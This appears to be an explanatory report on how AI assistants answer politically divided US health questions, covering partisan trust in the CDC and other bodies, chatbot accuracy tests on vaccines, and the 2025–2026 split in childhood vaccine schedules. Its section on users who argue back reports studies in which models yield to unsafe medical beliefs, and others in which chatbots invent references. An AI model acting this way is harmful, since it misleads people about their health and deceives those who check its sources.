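# How AI assistants should answer health questions when trust in health institutions divides by party

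## Who trusts which health institutions, and what makes a source credible?

Many people now ask general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, about health. In the United States, some of those questions now divide people by party, such as whether a newborn needs a hepatitis B vaccine or whether taking Tylenol in pregnancy can cause autism. An accurate answer usually relies on an institution that has gathered and weighed the evidence, but Americans differ by party in how much they trust such institutions to give reliable health information. Naming the institution may therefore make the same answer more believable to some readers and less believable to others, and since 2025 it has become harder to predict how a given reader will react. Most of the research comes from the United States, and its findings may not hold elsewhere.

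### How many people ask assistants about health

KFF (2026), a non-profit organisation that studies health policy, polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, and 32% said they had turned to an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. SSRS, a survey firm that works with KFF, reports that 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that 29% of the 2,480 adults KFF (2026) polled in May said they used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. Two years earlier the share was about one in six.

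These figures mostly count people who knew they were using AI, so they may miss those who search for a symptom and read the AI summary at the top of the results. The most common reason people gave KFF for asking a chatbot was wanting a quick answer, and about one in five said trouble getting or affording care was a major reason. Few adults trust AI tools for health information, though most of those who have used them for it do. KFF also found that people who frequently use AI or social media for health information were more likely than other adults to believe several false claims about vaccines. A poll cannot show whether the use or the belief came first, but many of the people asking hold views that an accurate answer would contradict.

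### The institutions

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the cabinet department in charge of federal health policy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines, has led it since February 2025. HHS includes the agencies named most often in health answers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks, publishes health statistics and recommends which vaccines people should get and at what age. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell and regulates the safety of most food. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for and carries out medical research.

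State health departments answer to state governments, not to HHS. They investigate local outbreaks, run vaccination programmes and help enforce state vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) is a private association of children's doctors and has no legal powers. It writes clinical guidance for its members, including a childhood vaccine schedule that now differs from the CDC's.

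### Trust in the CDC by party, 2020 to 2026

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, both parties trusted the CDC. *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) quotes KFF's president, Drew Altman, as saying that 85% of all Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the agency then. By 2023, only about four in ten Republicans trusted it for vaccine information, which KFF describes as about half the share who had trusted it on the coronavirus in early 2020. Part of that fall may come from the change of subject, since KFF's earliest question concerned a new virus and the later ones concerned vaccines. Trust among Democrats held steady, with 88% trusting the CDC's vaccine information in September 2023 (KFF, 2026). The familiar picture of Republicans as the party that distrusts health agencies comes from this period.

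The partisan gap in trust began to narrow after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. WYDaily (2025) reported KFF figures from that spring showing that trust in the FDA's vaccine information had fallen from 86% to 67% among Democrats since September 2023 and risen from 42% to 52% among Republicans. KFF also found that trust in the CDC among Democrats fell from 64% in September 2025 to 55% in January 2026, just after the agency cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Trust among Republicans was 43%, about the same as in 2023.

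*One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The share fell from 77% to 47% among independents and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. Among all adults, it had held at around 75% from 2022 to 2025 before dropping to 50%.

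In a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation (2025), 60% of Democrats trusted the CDC "a great deal"; a year later, 8% did. Among Republicans, that share went from 19% to 17%. A majority of Republicans trusted the agency in 2026, but most of them only "somewhat", so the new leadership had not increased strong trust among Republicans. In March 2025, 57% of Republicans had expected the new leadership to make them trust federal health recommendations more, and 76% of Democrats had expected to trust them less.

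### Why two good polls disagree

KFF reported in July 2026 that 58% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans trusted the CDC for reliable health information. The Harvard poll showed the opposite pattern, with trust 33 points higher among Republicans than Democrats. Overall trust nationwide was nearly the same in the two polls, at 50% and 51%.

The results of a third poll, by Ipsos (2026) for the news site Axios, fall between those of the other two. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports that Democrats' trust in the CDC fell from 81% in June 2025 to 66% in March 2026, and Republicans' from 69% to 63%.

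| Poll | Interviews | What people rated | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 13–20 January 2026 | CDC as a source of reliable vaccine information | 55% | 43% |
| Ipsos | 6–9 March 2026 | Trust in the CDC | 66% | 63% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | 19 March–1 April 2026 | CDC recommendations to improve health in general | 34% | 67% |
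| KFF | Published July 2026 | CDC as a source of reliable health information | 58% | 49% |

Timing does not explain the difference. Harvard conducted its interviews between two KFF polls that had results similar to each other, and less than two weeks after Ipsos had found the parties nearly level. For all four polls to have measured the same thing accurately, Democratic trust would have had to fall some 20 or 30 points in March and recover most of that by summer.

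The samples do not explain the difference between the polls either. Harvard and KFF both recruit from SSRS's standing panel of respondents, though KFF adds some people it reaches on prepaid mobile phones. Harvard counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while KFF (2026) groups them with other independents. KFF's partisans are therefore more committed, and one would expect them to show a wider gap in the direction Harvard found. Chance plays some part, since KFF's margin of error is about 6 points for each party and its nine-point Democratic lead is barely distinguishable from a tie. But chance cannot explain the 24-point difference between Democrats in the two polls.

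The fall from 92% to 34% compares answers to two Harvard polls that asked about trust in the CDC in different contexts. In 2025, interviewers asked about the CDC before any mention of Trump. In the later poll, they first asked people to recall how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office. They then said that new people had come in to lead the federal health agencies under Trump, and asked whether this made respondents trust those agencies more or less, before asking about current trust in the CDC. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, is quoted in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) as saying that this order makes polarised answers to the last question more likely.

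Question order may not fully explain Harvard's result. KFF's (2026) January questionnaire also mentioned Trump and both parties early on, so a mention of politics does not by itself produce that result. But KFF mentioned them in connection with living costs and health insurance, while Harvard tied the president to the agencies that people were about to rate. Two-thirds of Democrats had just said that the new leadership made them trust those agencies "a lot less", and they would have found it odd to express trust a moment later.

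The polls also differ in wording, as Harvard asked about recommendations and KFF about information. A Democrat might believe the CDC's count of measles cases but doubt its advice on which vaccines a child should have, because staff compile the count and political appointees influence the advice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* supports this reading. In its February 2026 survey, 67% of adults had confidence in the career scientists at federal health agencies, well above the share with confidence in the agencies' leaders. A poll that randomly assigned each respondent one version of the question would show how much of the gap each difference explains.

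Democrats trust the CDC much less than they did before 2025, in every survey series, and Republicans' trust remains far below its level in early 2020. It is still unclear which party now trusts the CDC more, and the answer seems to depend on how much the survey question brings politics to mind. Someone asking an assistant about a child's fever is probably closer to the frame of mind that KFF's question creates, while someone asking whether Kennedy has wrecked the CDC is closer to the one that Harvard's creates.

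### The distrustful group changes with the institution and the year

Even within one poll, which party distrusts health institutions more depends on the institution. The figures below come from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, and count respondents who trust each institution's recommendations "a great deal" or "somewhat".

| Institution | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
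|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 34% | 47% | 67% |
| FDA | 37% | 49% | 71% |
| Surgeon General | 47% | 58% | 73% |
| State health department | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Local health department | 77% | 62% | 66% |
| University scientists and researchers | 87% | 78% | 69% |
| Professional groups such as the AAP | 86% | 69% | 74% |

Republicans trust every federal body in the table more than Democrats do, while Democrats have more trust in all the other sources. The gaps outside the federal government are also smaller, because Republicans trust professional groups and university scientists at least as much as they trust the CDC. When an answer has to cite a source, this matters more than which party trusts the source more, since about three-quarters of Republicans and more than four-fifths of Democrats accept advice from bodies like the AAP. Independents trust doctors and state and local health departments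 less than either party does, though large majorities of all three groups trust doctors. The poll included only 370 independents, who lean towards neither party, so their figures are less precise than the others.

Small changes in what a source is called also affect how much people say they trust it. Two-thirds of adults in the Harvard poll trusted their state health department, whereas KFF found that 38% trusted their "state government officials" for health information. These groups may overlap and do related work, but people associate a health department with nurses and inspectors, and government officials with politicians.

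The year matters because partisans partly judge an agency by who is running it. KFF (2026) also asked whether the US government was more or less prepared for a pandemic than it had been in 2020. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of Democrats answering "less prepared" rose by 40 points to 67%, while the share of Republicans answering "more prepared" rose from 44% to 56%. Real events, including cuts to foreign aid and public health programmes, explain some of this change, but Democrats and Republicans responded to them in opposite ways. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told Grabenstein that it remains to be seen whether Republican trust will drop when a Democrat is next president. An assistant trained mostly on data from before 2025 would have learned a pattern that no longer holds, and one trained on data from 2026 may have the same problem after the next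 election.

The link between ideology and trust also varies between countries. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people, most of them in 2022 and 2023, for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. In the United States and several other Western countries, people on the right trusted scientists less than people on the left did. In parts of eastern Europe, south-east Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted them more, and in many countries political orientation made no clear difference. The survey asked about scientists, so its results may not apply to government agencies such as national health ministries. An assistant serving users worldwide could still wrongly assume from American data that conservatives everywhere distrust science.

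### The parts of credibility

Trust in an institution is a standing expectation, while credibility is how far a listener accepts a particular source as competent, honest and unbiased. In an early experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), students read identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, some were told that an article on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription came from a medical journal, and others that it came from a popular picture magazine. Students learned the facts equally well from either source, but just after reading, they moved further towards the article's view when they thought the source was credible. Four weeks later, that advantage had faded.

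Researchers first divided a source's credibility into expertise (whether it knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether it will tell the truth). Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argued that perceived bias is a third part and showed that it lowers credibility independently of the other two. For example, a grandmother who praises her grandson's piano playing may know music well and mean what she says, but listeners will still discount her praise because she is partial to him. Similarly, a reader can accept that the AAP's pediatricians know about vaccines and say what they believe, and still suspect that they have never seriously considered the other side.

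Americans are more likely to see vaccine scientists as competent than as unbiased or as sharing their values. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 66% of US adults agreed that scientists working on vaccines are competent and 54% that they are trustworthy, but only 45% that they give the public unbiased conclusions and 33% that they "share my values". Ratings of scientists in general were nearly the same. Most people who did not agree with these statements did not disagree either. Only 9% disagreed on competence and 24% on bias, and 45% were undecided on shared values. Many people have therefore formed a view of scientists' competence but not of whether scientists share their values.

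Federal agencies' main weakness is also doubt about their independence. KFF found in April 2026 that 40% of adults had confidence in the CDC to act without interference from outside interests, and 36% had confidence in the FDA to do so. Both parties share this doubt. In KFF's January poll, 44% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans had confidence in federal health agencies to make decisions based on science rather than officials' personal views. In the Harvard poll, 54% of Republicans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations, yet 67% said they trusted the CDC's recommendations. People evidently can trust a source they see as biased, perhaps because they like the direction of the bias.

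When a reader suspects a source of bias, it does little good for an assistant to offer more evidence of the source's expertise, such as another credential or another citation to the same agency. That reader might respond better to seeing the evidence itself, or to hearing that an organization with different leanings reached the same conclusion. Experiments would have to test whether such answers persuade anyone.

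### How experiments measure persuasion

Polls cannot show that naming a source changes what people believe, because people who trust the CDC differ from those who do not in other ways, such as age, schooling and news habits. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a group that reads the message under study or a comparison group that reads a different message or none. They then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups were formed at random, they should be alike in every other respect, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the message. The treatment effect is the average outcome among people who got the message minus the average among those in the comparison group.

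Suppose researchers recruit 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats. Half of each party reads an assistant's answer about the measles vaccine, and the other half reads an answer about something unrelated. The researchers then ask everyone whether the vaccine is safe. Among Republicans, 58% of those who read the vaccine answer say yes, compared with 50% of those who read the unrelated one, so the treatment effect is 8 points. Among Democrats, the shares are 86% and 80%, so the effect is 6 points. The difference in effect between the parties is 2 points.

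In this invented case, the vaccine answer worked on both parties, even though it narrowed the gap between them only from 30 points to 28. Political scientists call this pattern parallel persuasion, in which information moves all parties in the same direction by similar amounts, wherever they start. It is easy to miss in a poll, which shows only the distance between the parties.

Differences in effect between the parties are also hard to measure. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the 8-point effect among Republicans has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the 2-point difference between the parties has a margin of about 12. The true difference could be zero, or the answer could work much better on one party than on the other. Reducing that margin to 3 points would require about 13,000 people. A study of a few hundred people that reports a message worked equally well for both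 parties may have been too small to find a difference.

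## How accurate are assistants on politically disputed health questions?

A persuasive answer can still be wrong, so researchers have to test accuracy separately. Much of this testing concerns vaccines, where an assistant can go wrong in three ways. It can make a false general claim, such as that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. It can get a detail wrong in an otherwise correct answer, such as how many doses a teenager needs. Or it can leave out something the reader needs to know, such as that pregnant women should not have the MMR vaccine. In tests from 2025, assistants hardly ever endorsed a well-known vaccine myth when asked about it once. They got details wrong more often, and researchers know least about omissions.

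### How researchers tested vaccine answers

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which put 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines to 13 models in English, Spanish and Chinese. The format makes grading simple, but few people ask an assistant multiple-choice questions.

Other researchers had experts read whole answers. Laily and colleagues (*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, 2026) asked chatbots about the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes several cancers, and adapted some of their questions from a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies. Kusama and Kutsuna (*Evaluating ChatGPT's responses to vaccine-related questions*, 2025) and Reis, Bayer and colleagues (*Leveraging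 Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, 2026) varied the wording of their questions to see whether users who doubt vaccines get worse answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues that covered vaccines and four other subjects prone to misinformation.

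| Test | Assistants | Date of answers | Questions | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusama and Kutsuna | GPT-4o | 2024 | 20 pairs in Japanese, one supportive and one critical | 20 specialists in children's infectious diseases |
| Laily and colleagues | ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Docus | 22–28 February 2025 | 21 to 24 in each of eight conversations | Two researchers coded each answer |
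| Audit described by BMJ Group | Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok | February 2025 | 50, of which 10 on vaccines | Two experts |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro | October 2024 and July 2025 | 1,886 multiple-choice | Match with an answer key |
| Reis and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 11 myths, each in two wordings | Two medical experts, blind to the model |

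All of these answers come from models available in July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### False general claims

Reis and colleagues took their 11 myths from a list kept by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. The user either asked whether the myth was true, or asserted that clear evidence and expert consensus supported it and asked the assistant to compile that evidence. Both experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth, and the median score for scientific accuracy was 4.5 out of 5 with either wording. The researchers all work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, but it is fairly easy to judge whether an answer rejects a myth. A more important limit is that these myths are short and well known, so the models were probably trained on many rebuttals of them and might do worse on a new rumour.

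Laily and colleagues found no invented facts or wrong numbers in the HPV answers, all of which were either neutral or in favour of vaccination.

In Japan, Kusama and Kutsuna found no significant difference between ChatGPT's answers to supportive and critical questions about vaccines. Specialists gave both sets of answers a median of 4 out of 5 for clarity and 3 for how appropriately they dealt with the question. ChatGPT also wrote the questions, and its critical ones may be milder than those a parent who distrusts vaccines would ask.

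Assistants have become firmer about false claims. In January 2023, ChatGPT already dismissed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines, according to *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy*. But when a KFF researcher asked it that November whether ivermectin was an effective treatment for COVID-19, it answered that there was still some debate. Washington and Yilma, in *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, report that by August 2024 ChatGPT called more of KFF's 11 test claims false. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo, released in 2022, got 88% of the questions about misconceptions right, while the six newest models got 91% to 97%.

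The Tiller audit's headline figure, which seems to contradict all this, is a poor guide to how often an assistant misleads someone who asks an ordinary question about measles. HealthDay (2026) reports that the experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. The audit covered 250 answers on five subjects, and the assistants did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Tiller also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the questions were adversarial, meaning that the researchers designed them to stress-test the assistants.

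Grok's results depend on the test. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports the audit's finding that Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would explain, although overall quality did not differ significantly between the five assistants. On the vaccine benchmark, Grok-3 scored 90% in English, among the three best models, and got 94% of the misconception questions right. Grok may be weaker on difficult questions or on subjects other than vaccines.

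### Wrong details

All 13 models in Chen and colleagues' vaccine benchmark did worse on questions about dosing and recommendations than on questions about misconceptions, averaging 82.5% correct against 93.0%. The gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5 for GPT-4o, but 8 for GPT-4.5 and 9 for Grok-3, which are both newer than GPT-4o. Better models have therefore reduced this kind of error without eliminating it. Accuracy also varied by vaccine, from 90.5% for flu to 76.4% for dengue.

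Chen and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers from the three best models. Nearly half were overgeneralisations, in which the model picked a broadly true statement and ignored a condition specific to that vaccine. About a third misapplied a rule on dose intervals, the right age or who should not have the vaccine. One model chose a two-dose schedule for people aged 15 and over, who needed three doses. Another failed to recognise that a pregnant woman should not have a vaccine made from live, weakened virus.

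It makes sense that assistants would make more errors on details than on myths. The claim that vaccines cause autism is false for everyone, and thousands of web pages reject it in similar words. The right vaccine schedule depends on the person's age, health, earlier doses and country, and few pages may give it for a less common vaccine. An assistant can therefore correctly reject a politically disputed myth and still give someone the wrong schedule.

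To grade details, researchers also need an agreed source of correct answers. Chen and colleagues took their answers partly from the CDC, whose childhood vaccine schedule now differs from the AAP's. Anyone updating the benchmark would have to choose one schedule or accept both.

The models did best in English, at 86%, followed by Spanish at 84% and Chinese at 80%, but the questions differed between languages. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same 100 questions in each language, accuracy was about the same in all three. Some models did have trouble in particular languages, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 88% right in English and 46% in Chinese.

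Assistants, including newer models, also get references wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* covers a skin condition that is not politically disputed. Between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. In the Tiller audit, none of the five assistants produced a fully accurate reference list, and Laily and colleagues found some broken or irrelevant links. Such errors could do particular damage with readers who distrust health agencies and want to check the studies themselves, because readers who find that a cited paper does not exist have good reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

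### Omissions

A multiple-choice test cannot show what a model would leave out of a written answer, because the model only picks a letter. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on how well the models would do in open conversation. Even experts who read whole answers will miss omissions unless they first agree on what a complete answer contains.

The evidence on omissions is mostly indirect. The Japanese specialists wrote 81 comments on ChatGPT's answers. In 19 they complained of insufficient explanation, and in 38 they objected that the answers dwelt on COVID-19 vaccines, sometimes when the question had nothing to do with them. Outside vaccines, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, describes a test in which chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. The chatbots also suggested that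 heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

An informal test at the University of Pennsylvania shows that an answer can be free of false statements and still fall short. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases in 2026 by early October, more than any other state. Staff at the university's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine (Ross 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). It strongly recommended vaccination, cited the CDC's advice to have two doses, and answered that the best evidence shows no link to autism. When the staff asked what to tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. It also found a local practice that accepts unvaccinated children.

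The staff then asked for key papers showing the health risks of the MMR vaccine. ChatGPT replied that it would separate papers documenting real adverse effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed no papers. The vaccine does have real adverse effects. When the staff asked how to persuade a sceptical relative, ChatGPT itself mentioned fever and, more rarely, seizures caused by fever. A grader looking for false statements would have passed the answer about papers, but a parent who already suspected a cover-up might have seen that answer as part of it.

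Some readers may also miss information in an answer because the writing is too hard. Reis and colleagues scored the assistants' answers with a standard readability formula and found that all three assistants wrote at college level or above. The answers were even harder to read when the user claimed that experts agreed with the myth, although those users had the most to gain from a clear explanation.

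### When the user assumes the claim or argues back

In most tests of assistants on vaccine questions, researchers record the first answer and don't follow up. But a user who distrusts the answer may dispute it, and the assistant may then shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe, which is called accommodation or sycophancy.

Assistants sometimes fail to correct a false claim that the user takes for granted. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements from exam questions in many subjects. The researchers posed as students or professors who wanted reading on the statement and did not ask whether it was true. Only 65% of the answers pushed back at all, and 29% of all answers mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. In a further study of 300 people, these mixed answers sometimes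 failed to correct the false belief. The 66 answers about vaccine myths did much better, perhaps because those myths are so well known. But a grader who checks whether an answer refutes the myth may give credit for a correction that the user would overlook.

Two studies from August 2026 tested open disagreement about medical questions in general and got very different results. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 dialogues in which a user holds an unsafe belief, for example about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. The user first asks about it, then cites personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, 5.9% of first answers agreed with the unsafe belief, rising to 58.5% after the appeal to personal experience and 75.7% after the final demand. GPT-5.4-Mini did best but still agreed at least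 once in half of its conversations. An instruction not to accommodate the user reduced unsafe agreement over all five turns from 58% to 44%.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from National Institutes of Health websites. When a user challenged a model's correct answer with a false claim, the model gave in 7.0% of the time. When the false claim came in the user's first message, the rate was 2.5%.

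The kind of question probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the choice of models or the number of challenges. Ping and colleagues asked about facts that a reference work would contain, while the *MedPRESS* users wanted approval for something they meant to do. Grading matters too, because Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the user's belief, even if it included warnings. The choice of models does not explain the difference, because some models were in both studies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the user in 35% of its *MedPRESS* answers but gave in to only 0.4% of the challenges in the other study. The number of challenges explains little, since most *MedPRESS* answers were already unsafe after the first one.

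Neither study focused on vaccines, and a conversation about vaccines could resemble either of them. A model may hold its position on a factual question, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, but give way to a parent who insists on delaying a dose. Citing bad studies may not help the parent much in persuading the model. Ping and colleagues found that after a correct first answer, models gave in to 8.7% of challenges without evidence but only 5.7% of those that cited made-up expert guidelines. They gave in more often to users who claimed to be physicians. To find out how assistants handle disputes about vaccines, researchers would need to test current models over several rounds of argument about the familiar myths and the practical decisions that follow from them.

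### Why people who use AI for health believe more vaccine myths

In KFF's May 2026 poll, people who often used AI for health information were more likely to believe vaccine myths than those who never did, even if assistants nearly always reject these myths. Among adults who used AI for health information at least once a week, 35% thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children", compared with 20% of those who never did and 26% of adults overall. The link between AI use and belief in vaccine myths remained after KFF accounted for age, race and ethnicity, education and party.

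This does not show that assistants cause the belief, since people chose whether to use AI. Someone who thinks doctors are hiding the harms of vaccines has a reason to ask a chatbot instead, so the belief may lead people to use AI. Other factors may also lead to both. About one adult in six has no doctor or other provider they trust with health questions, and these people are more likely to believe vaccine myths. Some of them probably turn to AI because they lack a trusted provider. Social media use may be another factor, since 37% of those who used it weekly for health information believed the autism claim, and many of them probably use AI too. KFF does not list having a trusted provider or using social media among the factors it accounted for when comparing AI users with non-users.

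The pollsters asked about health information in general, so some of the weekly users may never have asked an assistant about vaccines. Most people who accepted the autism claim were unsure of it, with 22% of adults calling it "probably" true and only 4% "definitely" true.

Trends over time also do not show whether AI use affects belief in the autism claim. Weekly use of AI for health rose from 13% of adults in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, while belief in the claim barely changed, from 24% in June 2023 to 26% in May 2026. Even if weekly use caused the whole 15-point difference, 7 more users in every 100 adults would raise belief by only about 1 point, which is too small for KFF's poll to detect with its 3-point margin of error.

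Interviewing the same people several times would show whether the belief or the use came first, but only a randomised trial could rule out a common cause, such as losing a trusted doctor. Researchers could recruit adults who rarely use AI for health, record their beliefs about vaccines, and give a random half free access to an assistant and weekly reminders to ask it their health questions. People would have to ask in their own words, because neutral questions written by researchers would leave out the assumptions and arguments that lead to accommodation. After three months, everyone would answer the vaccine questions again, and researchers would compare the two groups as originally assigned. They would include people who ignored the reminders, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection.

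Suppose the reminders raised weekly use by 30 points, and belief in the autism claim ended up 1.5 points higher in the group that got them. Dividing 1.5 by 0.3 gives an effect of 5 points among the people who took up AI because of the reminders, if the reminders affected beliefs only through AI use. If weekly use raised belief by 15 points, the groups would differ by 4.5 points, and a trial of about 2,900 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that. The trial could also show that assistants reduce belief in the false claim. The researchers could read the conversations, with participants' permission, to see whether people who came to believe the claim had received false answers or rejected accurate ones.

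## What should an assistant say when official health bodies disagree?

Conflicting American vaccine schedules are a problem for parents and for researchers who grade assistants' answers. Until 2025, an assistant could usually repeat the CDC's advice and be right about both the science and the official position. Now the CDC, the White House, the AAP and the parent's state disagree on some questions, and on at least one question the CDC contradicts the research.

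### How American vaccine guidance split

The CDC used to say on its page about vaccines and autism that studies had found no link. On 19 November 2025, it rewrote the page to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not supported by evidence, because studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. The agency also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that suggest a link. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, then chair of the Senate health committee. Kennedy told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), a hostile account, says the CDC's own scientists were stunned.

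HHS promised to investigate what causes autism, including whether vaccines do. Nine months later, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that the project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines. In October, HHS (2026) announced a broader set of measures to improve how the government documents and investigates vaccine injuries.

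The childhood vaccine schedule changed soon after the autism page. In December 2025 President Trump told HHS to compare the schedule with those of other rich countries, and in January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases for which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the earlier number as 18 because it uses the 2024 schedule, when the CDC still recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children. The CDC stopped routinely recommending vaccines against hepatitis A and B, rotavirus, flu and meningococcal disease, and instead advised them for children at higher risk or left the choice to parents and their doctor.

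The government mainly argues that the US childhood vaccine schedule was out of step with those of peer countries. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) cites an HHS assessment that found the country recommended more childhood vaccines than any of its peers, and more than twice as many doses as some European nations. According to California Insider's *Trump Issues New Vaccine Order*, officials also argued that a schedule closer to other countries' would restore trust in public health, and that most of those countries reach high vaccination rates without mandates.

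Critics object to both the comparison and the process. A list of only the vaccines that every peer country recommends can be no longer than the shortest national schedule, however good the evidence for the vaccines it leaves out. Denmark vaccinates all children against ten diseases, and the CDC's January list was those ten plus chickenpox. Techdirt, a news site that strongly opposes the change, cites a Danish official who said that Denmark has free health care for everyone and a public that largely trusts its government. AMCP (2026), an association of managed-care pharmacists, notes that HHS published the assessment itself, apparently without peer review, and that its two authors became prominent for doubting COVID-19 vaccines.

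The AAP and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal court suspended the January schedule. It also suspended Kennedy's appointments to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the panel of outside experts that advises the CDC on vaccines. According to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), the plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out how agencies must make decisions. The ruling therefore concerned how the government changed the schedule and did not settle which schedule is better for children.

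Trump responded with two executive orders. In the first, in June, he ordered the CDC to align its schedule with the HHS assessment, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. In the second, on 10 August, he issued his own list of recommendations, again covering 11 diseases. The August order also calls for splitting the MMR vaccine into separate shots and presses states to loosen their vaccine requirements, according to *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026). Merck stopped selling separate measles, mumps and rubella shots in the United States in 2009, so parents who wanted to follow that advice might not be able to get them. Trust for America's Health (2026), a public health group, objected that the order bypassed independent expert review. Healthcare Journal counted more than 210 medical, health and patient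 groups that opposed it.

The dispute was still in court on 6 October, when a government lawyer argued that the March ruling had stopped the advisory committee from meeting at all, because a judge might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The appeal judges had doubts about the ruling, and one judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. More than a dozen states have brought their own case against the vaccine changes, and New York and Vermont joined them that week, according to a news digest from Viral Truths.

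The AAP's schedule still recommends that all children get the vaccines the CDC removed from its routine list. Many states have also stopped following the CDC. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and several north-eastern states formed another. Florida, by contrast, planned to end vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) cites states' independence as one reason not to expect an immediate or sweeping effect from the August order. The order also did not immediately change what health insurers must cover, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, a briefing by the law firm Groom.

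### Why citing the official source no longer settles an answer

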